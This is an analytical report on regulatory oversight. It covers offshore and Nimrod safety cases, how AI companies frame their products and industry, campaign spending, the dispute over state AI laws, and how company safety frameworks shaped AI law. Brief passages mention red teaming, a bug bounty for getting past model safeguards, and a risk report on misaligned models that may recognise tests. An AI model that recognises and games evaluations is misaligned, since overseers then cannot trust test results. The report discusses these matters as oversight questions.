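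Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the inquiry and made 106 recommendations in 1990. *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date* (Thompson and Taylor, 2018) quotes the first, that each operator should submit a safety case for each of its installations. The government made this a legal requirement in 1992 and put the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national workplace-safety regulator, in charge of assessing the safety cases. An operator must show that it has identified the hazards that could cause a major accident, that its management systems can control them, and that it has reduced the risks as far as is reasonably practicable. After November 1995, nobody could lawfully run an installation without a safety case that HSE had accepted.

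By March 1995, HSE's assessors had sent companies 13 notes on problems that had to be solved before their safety cases could be accepted and 575 on problems that might prevent acceptance, according to HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995). In a sample of the notes, nearly 45 per cent concerned engineering and about 40 per cent concerned the company's hazard analysis. Operators responded with changes such as fitting new equipment and improving the fire protection of escape routes. HSE thought the indirect effect of the assessments might be as large as the direct one, because companies that expected close questioning had a reason to find faults before the assessors did.

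HSE also estimated the effect on deaths by adding up the expected deaths in 13 safety cases that gave enough figures. The total fell from four a year before the planned improvements to 1.19 afterwards, and three old platforms accounted for 82 per cent of the reduction. These figures came from the safety cases, so they are the operators' predictions, not a record of actual deaths. HSE warned that the regulations were probably not the only cause. Of the 21 companies in a survey it commissioned, nine said the regulations had directly influenced how they managed safety, and most of the others gave more credit to Cullen's report. Managers complained about paperwork. The industry had spent an estimated £1.2 billion to £1.4 billion on the regime by the end of 1995.

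Later data on leaks of oil and gas, which can cause explosions, give a better test. Acheampong and colleagues analysed leaks from 1995 to 2011, allowing for the number, age, type and location of installations. The rate fell by 3.2 per cent a year. They credit the commitment of the operators and the regulator, but the trend is no longer statistically significant once the model includes the oil price. They also have no figures from before the regulations and no comparison with another country.

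The timing raises another doubt. Their year-by-year estimates stay within 8 per cent of the 1995 level until 2004, then run 26 to 42 per cent below it from 2006 to 2010. The estimate for 2011 is nearly five times the 1995 level, probably because of a problem with the data. If accepting a safety case were enough to reduce leaks, the fall should have come sooner. It fits better with the years when HSE was running a campaign to inspect the maintenance of safety-critical equipment, though this kind of model can't separate the effect of the campaign from that of the safety cases.

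The recent record is good on major leaks and worse on routine practice. *Hydrocarbon Releases* (2026), published by the offshore industry's trade body, OEUK, gives provisional figures showing no major leaks in 2024 or 2025 and a fall in the next category, "significant" leaks, from 27 to 19. But inspectors found problems that an official who read only safety cases would not have known about. Astutis, a training company, summarises an HSE report in which inspectors rated 30 per cent of the topics they assessed in 2024 as poor or worse and found 616 breaches, in a year without deaths. HSE's *Offshore process isolation failures present major accident hazard risk* (December 2025) warned that inspectors were still finding serious failings in how operators isolate equipment before working on it, the kind of job that went wrong on Piper Alpha.

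### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, an RAF Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan just after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Leaking fuel had probably reached a very hot pipe. The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, to investigate, and he published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009.

The manufacturer, BAE Systems, wrote the first two parts of the aircraft's safety case, and a project team at the Ministry of Defence wrote the third, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage of the review quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have found the danger and prevented the crash.

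BAE Systems had not finished assessing the hazards it left "Open" (40 per cent) or "Unclassified" (30 per cent), which included the fire risk from the hot pipe. At meetings in 2004 the company gave the impression that the work was complete, and deliberately did not disclose how much remained. The ministry's team did not read the reports carefully, and QinetiQ approved the work without reading any of them. When the team then had to decide what to do about the outstanding risks, it rated the fire hazard "Tolerable".

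Haddon-Cave found that nearly everyone had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as a form to fill in. This assumption affected them much as a familiar category affects a regulator, although no lobbyist had promoted it. It persisted despite a warning in November 2004, when a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod. Cost-cutting also played a part, since the ministry's logistics organisation was trying to reduce its costs by 20 per cent in five years. BAE Systems misled its customer, but the customer could have found the gaps by opening the reports.

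In *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, a speech to the oil industry on the 25th anniversary of Piper Alpha, Haddon-Cave (2013) warned of "paper safety" and of a culture that rewarded people for agreeing. He advised organisations that pay others to do safety work to remain "an intelligent customer", able to judge what they are buying. He wanted military safety cases to be short, written in-house and renamed "risk cases". The new name is a modest reform, but it would prompt writers to look for danger instead of arguing for a conclusion they had already reached. The ministry also set up a separate Military Aviation Authority, because the organisation that flew the Nimrods had in effect been checking itself.

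### Conditions for real oversight

These cases suggest five conditions for real oversight, all of which an outsider can check. Officials need the power to reject a firm's description by reclassifying the product or refusing permission to operate. They need staff who can test the firm's claims, and it helps if expert opponents are also looking for mistakes. They need raw evidence, such as test results and accident records, as well as the firm's summary. They should also have a penalty that they are willing to impose on a firm that misleads them.

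| Condition | Uber at the EU court | Uber in California | Offshore safety cases | Nimrod safety case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Power to reject the description | Yes | Yes, including by creating a category | Yes, by refusing acceptance | Yes, but the ministry was judging its own aircraft |
| Staff able to test claims | Partly, since the judges relied on facts from the Spanish court | Yes | Yes | In post, but they did not test them |
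| Opponents with expertise | Taxi drivers | Taxi companies and city agencies | Few, apart from workers' safety representatives | None |
| Raw evidence | Basic facts about fares and payments | Trip and accident data, with disputes over access | Inspections and leak reports | Yes, in reports that officials did not read properly |
| Penalty for misleading accounts | Not at issue | Yes, and the commission used it | Yes, including prosecution | None before the crash |

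The Nimrod column is the most instructive because the ministry had the authority and the documents it needed, but nobody with a reason to find fault. Taxi companies had an obvious reason to find fault with Uber. They could be useful critics despite having a stake in the outcome, as CME did when it criticised FTX's plan for clearing trades.

Oil platforms have no comparable opponents, so the offshore regime depends heavily on HSE's own specialists. This suggests capable staff can partly make up for a lack of expert opponents. Facebook's Libra currency faced both capable staff and expert opponents, because central banks were experts on money and saw the project as a threat. The FAA had expert staff and the power to demand more training for the 737 MAX, but the officials who set the training did not have the evidence that MCAS operated at ordinary speeds.

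The case for penalties is the weakest of the five. The threat of prosecution did not stop Boeing's pilots from hiding what they knew, and Uber resisted the commission again after its 2016 fine. Penalties may still deter companies that never appear in a decision, but these cases can't show that.

This analysis rests on four main cases and a few comparisons, most of them famous because something went badly wrong or a powerful company lost. The five conditions were drawn from these cases, so they naturally fit them. The two Uber decisions also show only that officials classified the company for themselves, and the offshore regime, the only one of the four with long-run safety figures, has an ambiguous record. A proper test would score many regulators on the five conditions before their industries' outcomes were known, and would include industries where nothing notable happened.

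## How AI companies describe their products and their industry

Uber did one job, so officials could see that it sold car rides, however the company described itself. A chatbot built on a general-purpose AI model can draft contracts, tutor children and comfort the bereaved, and American law puts those jobs in different categories. Its maker therefore has more room to choose how officials see it. AI companies and their allies also describe the industry as a whole, for example as being in a race with China, and these descriptions can affect whether lawmakers regulate AI at all.

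### One chatbot under four descriptions

Suppose a start-up sells a companion chatbot called Tamsin for $12 a month. The app remembers what users tell it, asks about their day and suggests breathing exercises when they can't sleep. Many users are lonely, and some are depressed. The start-up's lawyers could describe Tamsin in four ways, each partly true.

| Description | Who oversees it | What evidence they ask for |
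| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary software | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general and the courts | None before launch, but they can later ask whether the app misled or harmed people |
| Wellness product | The FDA, which leaves low-risk wellness products alone, and the FTC | None before launch, if the claims avoid diseases and the risk is low |
| Medical device | The FDA | Proof before sale, probably including a clinical trial |
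| Protected speech | Judges, who decide whether the government may restrict it | The government has to justify the restriction |

The FTC polices unfair and deceptive business practices. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI and the maker of Character.AI, to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children. In October 2026 eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI over claims that ChatGPT harms minors, according to Hashim and Irwin's *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (2026). The attorneys general relied on consumer-protection law, which works after a product is on sale, when the evidence includes injuries.

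Products described as wellness tools get only light oversight from the FDA. DLA Piper's *FDA updates its Clinical Decision Support and General Wellness Guidances* (2026) explains that the Cures Act of 2016 excluded some software from the legal definition of a medical device, including software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to diagnosing or treating disease. Under its general wellness policy, revised in January 2026, the FDA also leaves alone products that might still be devices if their makers intend them only for general wellness and they pose little risk. Tamsin's advertisements could promise to help people relax, but a promise to treat an anxiety disorder would make the product a medical device. Faegre Drinker's *Key Updates in FDA’s 2026 General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a law firm's guide, advises companies to check that their labels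 and marketing don't mention specific diseases.

A seller's own words strongly affect how its product is classified, but courts also look at conduct. Judges apply the Howey test to what a token seller does, and the EU's court looked at how much control Uber had over its drivers. The FDA starts from the use the maker intends, which is why it could not regulate Sottera's e-cigarettes as drugs. But JD Supra's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator* warns that a product's functions can also bring it under FDA oversight. This could matter for Tamsin, because a user may type that they want to die, whatever the advertisements promised.

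The FDA issued the January revisions without asking for public comment. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) calls this unusual for changes of this size. Commissioner Marty Makary said in a video that the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation" in AI. Neither document mentions AI, but the law firm Foley & Lardner told its clients that they address AI "chatbots". The day after the revisions, the agency withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software, as Sheppard Mullin's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* (2026) reports. Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Updates Two Digital Health Final Guidance Documents* points out that FDA guidance creates no enforceable duties, so a later commissioner could treat Tamsin more strictly without any change in the law.

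If the start-up wants doctors to prescribe Tamsin for depression, it must go to the FDA first. It could claim substantial equivalence to an older device or apply as a new kind of device, and officials would probably want a clinical trial either way. Rejoyn, a smartphone programme for depression that the FDA cleared in 2024, went through a trial with 386 patients. Unlike Rejoyn, which gives patients a fixed course of exercises, Tamsin writes new sentences for every user, and its behaviour may change whenever the start-up switches to a newer AI model, so a trial of one version is weaker evidence about the next. The FDA had not authorised any generative AI device for mental health when its outside advisers discussed the subject in November 2025.

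Describing the product as speech would move the burden of proof from the start-up to the government. Judges usually expect a government that restricts speech because of its content to prove that the restriction prevents a serious harm. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to children, partly because the state could not prove that the games harmed them.

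Megan Garcia's lawsuit tested this description. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, an app where users talk to fictional characters. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* she argued that the company had released a defective and dangerous product. The company asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss the case, arguing that the First Amendment protects the chatbots' words as it protects dialogue in video games. It also cited older cases in which courts had dismissed claims that a rock song or the game Dungeons & Dragons had led young people to suicide.

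In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed. She was "not prepared" at that stage to hold that the chatbots' output was speech, because the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model should count as speech. She treated the app as a product for Garcia's claims about its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas the chatbots expressed. She also accepted that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech. The defendants agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court ruled on these questions.

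The speech argument has merit beyond helping companies avoid liability. A government with full control over what chatbots may write could order them not to criticise officials or discuss abortion, and users would lose something the First Amendment exists to protect. But rules about age checks or crisis helplines do not depend on anyone's opinions, and Conway's distinction between design and ideas leaves room for them.

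California has since created a legal category for products like Tamsin, much as its utilities commission did for Uber. Since January 2026, its companion chatbot law has required operators to tell users they are talking to a machine if they might otherwise think it is a person, to have a procedure for users who mention suicide, and to remind children to take breaks. Users harmed by a violation can sue. The start-up could not avoid these duties by calling Tamsin ordinary software or a wellness product, but calling it speech might work, because the Constitution's protection of speech overrides state law.

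### Protective techniques with legal side effects

Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, examine six techniques and practices that companies present as protecting privacy, reducing bias or making AI safer. They borrow a distinction from the legal scholar Tim Wu, who wrote in 2003 about file-sharing programs. Some techniques help a company avoid existing law by putting its activity outside the law's definitions or making the activity harder to detect. Others help it influence future law.

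Encryption is an example of avoidance. In 2018 Google and Mastercard agreed to share encrypted data so that Google could learn whether people who saw an online advertisement later bought something in a shop. They used a method called private set intersection. In a common version, each company scrambles its own customer list with a secret key, then uses that key to scramble the other company's already scrambled list. The order of scrambling makes no difference, so a customer on both lists ends up with the same code, and the companies can count the matches without reading each other's names.

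The scrambled lists do hide people's names. But many privacy laws cover only information that identifies a person, so a company can argue that they don't apply to the lists, even though Google learns more about how its advertising affects people. Similarly, companies that run end-to-end encrypted messaging apps can't read their users' messages, which protects users from snooping but also prevents the companies from giving the messages to investigators.

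Yew and Judge make the same argument about federated learning, which trains a model on users' own devices and sends back only the resulting changes to the model. In 2021 Google told the European Commission that the EU's AI Act should favour such techniques, and that they would make it hard for a company to "provide direct access to datasets" as the draft required. Companies also train models on synthetic (computer-generated) data, which they promote as a way to protect privacy and correct bias. Using synthetic data also supports the argument that companies need not get real people's consent or pay authors. Critics call the practice "copyright laundering" when the system that generated the data had itself learned from copyrighted work.

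Open-source releases, which let outsiders download and adapt a model, can influence future law. Google argued in 2021 that the AI Act should exclude open-source software because it was critical to innovation. The final Act exempts free and open-source AI systems, except for high-risk uses, banned practices and some transparency duties. Whether a system counts as open source therefore affects which rules apply to it. Meta calls its Llama models open source, but others dispute the label.

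Yew and Judge find that companies call their evaluations, the tests that measure what a model can do, rigorous when explaining why the public can rely on them, but call the science "nascent" when legislators propose to make testing compulsory. In a 2024 letter to California's lawmakers about a safety bill, SB 1047, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the immaturity of the science "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". OpenAI had made a similar point to the US government in 2023.

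Both descriptions can be true, since a test may be the best available this year and out of date the next. This is a good reason not to write a particular test into a statute, but a much weaker reason to leave testing voluntary, because a law can require companies to test and share the results without specifying the method.

Alignment, the work of making a model behave as people intend, is the clearest example of a company's term entering official language. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, AI models judge another model's answers against a written list of principles. A European Parliament document said this method "ensures" that the AI follows the rules, and used the language of compliance. Yew and Judge worry that such wording makes the model seem lawful by design and lets automated checks replace human oversight. Edelman found that judges came to treat employers' grievance procedures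 in much the same way, as signs of compliance with the law.

Yew and Judge look for the legal effects that public descriptions of these techniques leave out. They do not argue that the techniques fail to protect people, or that companies always promote them for the wrong reasons. Their evidence comes largely from companies' announcements and letters to governments, and from other scholars' work, so it shows what companies argued for better than what they obtained. Google got an open-source exemption in the AI Act but no explicit exemption for its privacy techniques. Officials could still use Yew and Judge's approach by asking which evidence a protective technique would put out of their reach.

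### Innovation, red tape and the race with China

The broadest descriptions concern the industry as a whole. Supporters of light regulation argue that rules delay useful inventions, that existing bureaucracy already costs too much, and that the United States must stay ahead of China. Babin (2026), a member of Congress, makes the last argument in *Trump sees the China threat*, saying that American leadership depends on smart policy rather than government control.

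Each argument can be right about a particular rule. If Tamsin helps people who can't afford a therapist, a two-year wait for approval harms those who go without it, and they will never know. Filing the same report with three agencies doesn't make anyone safer either. But companies can invoke "innovation" and "red tape" as easily against a good rule as against a bad one. To test these arguments, an official needs to know what a specific duty would cost and what harm it would prevent, and companies hold most of the cost figures.

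The argument that regulation would help China catch up presents a safety rule as a danger to the United States. Whether it holds depends on how large the American lead is, whether the rule slows research or only requires tests, and whether the government could hold China back by other means, such as limits on chip exports. China also regulates AI, and since 2023 it has required companies to pass a security assessment and register before offering some generative AI services to the public.

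For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how the industry influences American regulation. They counted the interviews in which each channel of influence came up.

| Channel of influence | Interviews that identified it (of 17) |
| --- | --- |
| Agenda-setting | 15 |
| Advocacy | 13 |
| Academic capture | 10 |
| Information management | 9 |
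| Cultural capture through status | 7 |
| Media capture | 7 |

The experts worried most about no regulation, weak regulation or rules that overemphasized some goals at the expense of others. These counts show what well-informed people believed when the United States had little AI law to capture, but not how strong each channel is. The top answer is still informative because the experts placed most of the industry's influence at the stage when officials decide what the problem is. In the EU studies, citizen groups had done better than business at that stage, though AI companies may be an exception because officials depend on them to explain what the technology can do.

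*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) lists 27 mechanisms of regulatory capture in five categories, based on existing research and media coverage. The researchers then read 100 news articles, marked every passage that fitted one of the mechanisms, and found 249 instances. The most common categories were influence over public debate and knowledge, and evasion of law, such as contentious readings of copyright or privacy rules. The arguments that most often accompanied the mechanisms were that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape, and that the national interest requires light regulation.

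The count is good evidence of which arguments were prominent but poor evidence of how much capture took place. Birhane and colleagues chose articles published around four events between 2023 and 2025, when negotiators were finishing the EU's AI Act and governments were holding AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. Lobbying is unusually intense and visible at such times. Journalists are also more likely to report pressure on officials than to report that officials ignored it, and private phone calls usually go unreported. The study has no comparison group, such as articles about another industry, so nobody can tell whether 249 is high.

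The definition is also much wider than Carpenter and Moss's. A company that breaks copyright law has evaded regulation without capturing anybody, and a minister who says rules stifle innovation may have believed it for years. To meet their stricter standard, a researcher would have to follow some of the 249 instances through to an official decision.

### Campaign money on both sides

AI investors have used campaign money as well as arguments to oppose stricter regulation. *AI Industry Picks up Crypto’s Big Money Playbook* (Moore, 2025) reports the launch of Leading the Future, a group with $100 million and plans to defeat candidates who favoured stricter regulation. Its largest donors include Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and the founders of a16z. The group copied Fairshake, the crypto super PAC that a16z had helped to fund. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes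 the method as building a huge fund, punishing opponents of the industry's preferred rules and giving money to allies in both parties.

Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national set of AI rules that overrides state laws. Unlike Fairshake, it faced a well-funded opponent from its own industry, a network called Public First that wants stronger safeguards. Amodei gave the network $1 million, and Anthropic gave millions to a related nonprofit, Public First Action, on condition that it did not spend the money on elections. Public First Action also announced a $15 million campaign to win Republican support for AI safeguards, according to Baeza Garcia's *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project* (2026).

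*The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (Campaign Legal Center, 2026) reports that AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to political groups before the midterms. The sum shows how much they thought was at stake, but it doesn't measure pressure for weak rules, because some of the money came from people who wanted strict ones.

The two networks' most expensive contest was the Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district in June 2026. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act on frontier AI, and Public First spent about $15 million for him (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future defeated a prominent opponent without weakening support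 for his position.

After that the networks moved their money to safer races. Sledge found that by late October only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to competitive races in the general election. The most they spent on such a race was $4.8 million in support of Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline". The same day, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures. Leading the Future received no new donations between July and September, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

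These results are evidence against the idea that money could buy the industry's preferred policy in 2026. They don't rule out a less visible effect, since a legislator who saw $8 million spent against Bores may have decided not to sponsor an AI bill.

### The dispute over state AI laws

Congress has tried to stop states from regulating AI before agreeing on any rules of its own. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

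Supporters of a single national rulebook call separate state laws a "patchwork". They argue that a developer releasing the same model in all fifty states might have to satisfy fifty definitions of a serious incident, which a small company can afford less easily than a large one. They add that the most serious risks, such as cyberattacks on infrastructure, concern national security, which is a federal responsibility. Opponents reply that states have acted because Congress has not. They warn that cancelling state laws without replacing them would leave large developers with few duties, and that a federal law that is hard to update might soon be out of date. Both sides can accept a national rulebook in principle, but they disagree about how strong it must be before states give up their own laws.

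The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026, offers such an exchange. It would require outside evaluators to assess AI companies for catastrophic risk, and would override state laws on frontier AI in California, New York and Illinois. In October Politico published a rival draft that Anthropic had been circulating to a few congressional offices. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) explains that safety advocates disliked the draft because evaluators could certify themselves, and so might compete to offer the cheapest and least troublesome audit. They also disliked that the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court to block a dangerous model. The judge would have to weigh the harm that blocking would cause the developer, its users and the public, but would not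 have to weigh the harm of leaving the model on sale.

The draft would also have overridden the three states' frontier laws and stopped state courts and legislatures from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Hashim thinks its provisions on company security and on AI systems that do AI research are better than the FRONTIER Act's. There is also a legitimate reason to give judges a role, because an administration could use the power to block models against a company it dislikes. Hashim suspects that Anthropic had this in mind after how the government treated it.

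Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, said the company's draft AI safety bill translated policies it had already published into "legislative language". Mowshowitz objects in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026) that such a draft sets the starting point for bargaining. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company promised changes. Cimino conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough".

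### Amodei's plan and the charge of capture

On 30 November 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a stronger law than his company's draft. Stanton's *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (2026) describes Amodei's five principles.

- Companies would assess the risks each time they begin training a frontier model or start using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
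- Government agencies, or organisations that they license, would test the models. The government could block a release, and could also block training or internal use.
- Evaluators from outside the company would work inside it with roughly the access of an employee.
- A company would have to wait before using a much more capable model to help build the next one. This would keep AI systems from improving themselves without human involvement.
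- The law would moderate the pace at which the whole industry's models improve.

Officials can't examine a model that only a company's own staff use, and the plan addresses this problem. Amodei argues that the law must bind every company because one careless company could endanger the public. He answers the objection that slowing down would cost American companies their lead over China by proposing tighter controls on chips and data centres. He considers a complete halt impossible and undesirable.

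The essay and the leaked draft differ on the points that had angered safety advocates.

| | Anthropic's draft bill (October) | Amodei's essay (November) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who tests the models | Evaluators who certify themselves | Government agencies or evaluators they license |
| Who can stop a dangerous model | A federal court, if the Commerce Department persuades it | The government, through a defined administrative process |
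| State laws on frontier AI | Federal law overrides them | States may go further in most areas |

Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they comply with the new law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with him on liability and state laws, but considers the safety practices that Anthropic presents as a model for the industry badly inadequate. The two documents were written six weeks apart, and either the criticism changed the company's position or the essay describes ideals that the company's lobbyists had not expected to become law. The next draft bill will be better evidence of the company's position than the essay.

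David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called the November plan "regulatory capture". His reason, quoted in VandeHei and Allen's *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (2026), was that the plan consists of "fixed costs that big labs can absorb". If compliance cost $20 million a year, a company with $40 billion in revenue would spend 0.05 per cent of it on compliance, while a start-up with $50 million would spend 40 per cent. Stigler expected established firms to seek rules of this kind.

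Sacks had made a related objection to the October draft, which would count any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations as a frontier model. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he warned that this threshold would eventually cover much smaller companies. Falling computing prices would have that effect. If a training run of that size costs $20 million and the price of computing halves every two years, the same run will cost $2.5 million six years later. But Sacks also allowed that some of the draft's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, so much of his objection is to the threshold. Lawmakers can address that by raising the threshold over time or adding a company-size test, as California did when it kept its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Some safety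 advocates would object to a wide exemption, because people can download small models and strip out their safeguards.

In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that Anthropic had argued for regulation even when this brought charges of regulatory capture. His plan would let the government block Anthropic's own models, which would be an odd thing to seek if the company only wanted to hamper its rivals. Anthropic has also committed to waiting 14 days before using a new model to help improve later ones, while the plan would require 60 to 90 days. The company has postponed training its next model from November to January.

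*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), a response to the September essay, points out that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. A limit on the whole industry's speed could keep the leader in front, but it could also hurt the leader most, since the company with the best model gains most from using it in research and its rivals would have time to catch up. Which effect would be larger depends on the details of the limit. Karpf's main objection, which applies in either case, is that the public should not leave such decisions to Amodei even if his concern is genuine.

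Sacks thought Anthropic's October draft would burden too many companies, while safety advocates thought it would restrain Anthropic too little. Both could be right, since a single bill could cover many firms and ask little of the largest. That combination would suit a dominant company better than either strict rules or none. Under Carpenter and Moss's test, critics would also need to show that Anthropic intended this result and that Congress adopted it, but Congress has not passed such a bill.

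Some critics, such as Dickinson, distrust any central AI regulator, whoever proposes it. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns, as Dickinson does, about officials who defer to AI companies. It adds that a regulator would also affect the interests of lawyers, teachers, doctors and media companies, all of whom AI threatens. The regulator could therefore end up serving these groups, a form of capture that would hurt AI companies.

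Embedded evaluators would reduce the knowledge gap, but they would work alongside the people they assess, and Kwak's theory predicts that some would come to share the company's outlook. The Boeing employee who did certification work for the FAA and accepted the company's wording on MCAS illustrates the risk, though Amodei's evaluators would come from outside the company. Limited terms and an employer other than the AI company would help keep them independent.

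On the day Amodei published his plan, Altman and Brockman made a similar call for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed a global agreement to keep humans in control. Brockman is also among the largest donors to Leading the Future. His positions are compatible if he wants strict national limits on the most powerful models and no state laws, but voters in New York's 12th district saw only the campaign against the co-author of a frontier safety law. The leading companies had signed a voluntary agreement at the White House in September to police themselves, and by December Congress had passed no law to enforce it.

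Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress in January 2027, and a spokesperson for Chuck Schumer, their leader in the Senate, has said AI will be a top priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expects the Trump administration to veto whatever they pass. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so an override would need many Republican votes.

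## How company safety policies became the language of AI law

California, New York and the European Union have passed laws on frontier AI, though Congress has not. All three laws rely heavily on safety frameworks, which are developers' written policies on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, almost two years before any law called for one. Anthropic and its rivals borrowed terms for their policies from biology laboratories, oil platforms and the armed forces, where outsiders often had some power over the people doing the work, and legislators later took those terms from the companies.

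### Words from more dangerous industries

Anthropic's 2023 policy sorted AI models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled loosely on biosafety levels. American biology laboratories use four biosafety levels, from BSL-1 for harmless microbes to BSL-4 for viruses such as Ebola. Two federal health agencies set out these levels in a manual that is only advisory, so they resemble a voluntary company policy in that respect. But a laboratory that keeps Ebola or anthrax must also register with the government, let the FBI screen its staff and admit inspectors, and officials can fine or prosecute it if it doesn't.

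Anthropic adopted the numbered levels without the registration or the inspectors, and decided for itself which level each model needed. This decision is harder than in biology, because a scientist who works with Ebola knows which level applies, while an AI developer has to find out what its model can do. When it announced version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic (2026) reported that its models passed most of the quick biology tests it could run. It could therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive. The company had applied its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 as a precaution.

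Safety cases came from industries such as nuclear power and offshore oil, where a regulator must accept the document before a company may operate. The offshore requirement followed the Piper Alpha disaster. Some regulators also ask for numerical estimates of risk. Britain's nuclear regulator expects a safety case to estimate the yearly chance that an accident will kill someone living near the site, and aims for a chance below one in a million.

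Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, is structured like a safety case. It makes eight main claims about misaligned models, which pursue goals their makers did not intend, and supports some of them with narrower claims. Its headings describe risks in terms such as "low", "very unlikely" and "somewhat likely to be mitigated". The report discloses its weaknesses more openly than the Nimrod safety case did, including the possibility that models recognise tests more often than the company believes. But it does not need a regulator's approval, and under the company's policy, the chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate.

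Red teaming comes from Cold War exercises in which some American officers played the Soviet side. It never involved a licence or a permitted failure rate. Its value depended on the red team's freedom to embarrass the planners, which the armed forces did not always allow. In a 2002 exercise called Millennium Challenge, a retired Marine general, Paul Van Riper, sank 16 simulated American warships with missiles and small boats. The organisers refloated the ships and restricted his tactics, and he gave up command of the red force in protest.

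AI companies pay outsiders to attack their models, but the companies choose what the outsiders may attack and what counts as success. Anthropic runs a "bug bounty" that rewards people who get past its safeguards. In February 2026 it set a goal of building an internal system that would find weaknesses at least as well as all the bounty's participants combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company compared its automated system with the bounties it ran from April to September, and marked the goal complete in October. The bounties gave Anthropic a real outside comparison, but the company set the goal and measured the result itself.

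### From company policy to international promise

The idea of a safety framework came partly from outside the companies. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, is by someone who developed the idea in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. The aim was to give companies a reason to build protections quickly. If a company's policy forbids it to train a more capable model until certain protections exist, its engineers have to build them or stop. Anthropic calls these rules "if-then" commitments. For example, if a model can help someone with an ordinary science degree make a biological weapon, the company must block such requests and protect the model from theft.

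OpenAI published a similar policy in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Later that month, at an AI summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced. Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025, setting out the point at which severe risks became "intolerable". Each also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risks below that point.

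Under the Seoul text, companies were to set these thresholds with input from "trusted actors", including their home governments "as appropriate". Governments therefore endorsed the form of the company policies and left the companies to decide how much risk was too much. Yew and Judge argue that if-then commitments steer officials towards voluntary standards in this way and present the industry as the technical authority. But the Seoul commitments also changed what some companies did. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon had no such frameworks when they signed, and all three published one around the deadline.

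### The framework becomes a legal duty

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including through adversarial testing, reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. An annex gives red teaming as an example of adversarial testing. Independent experts drafted the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI for the European Commission. It was published in July 2025 and explains how to comply with the Act. A company that signs must write a safety framework, say which levels of risk it will accept, and send the framework and a report on each model to the Commission's AI Office.

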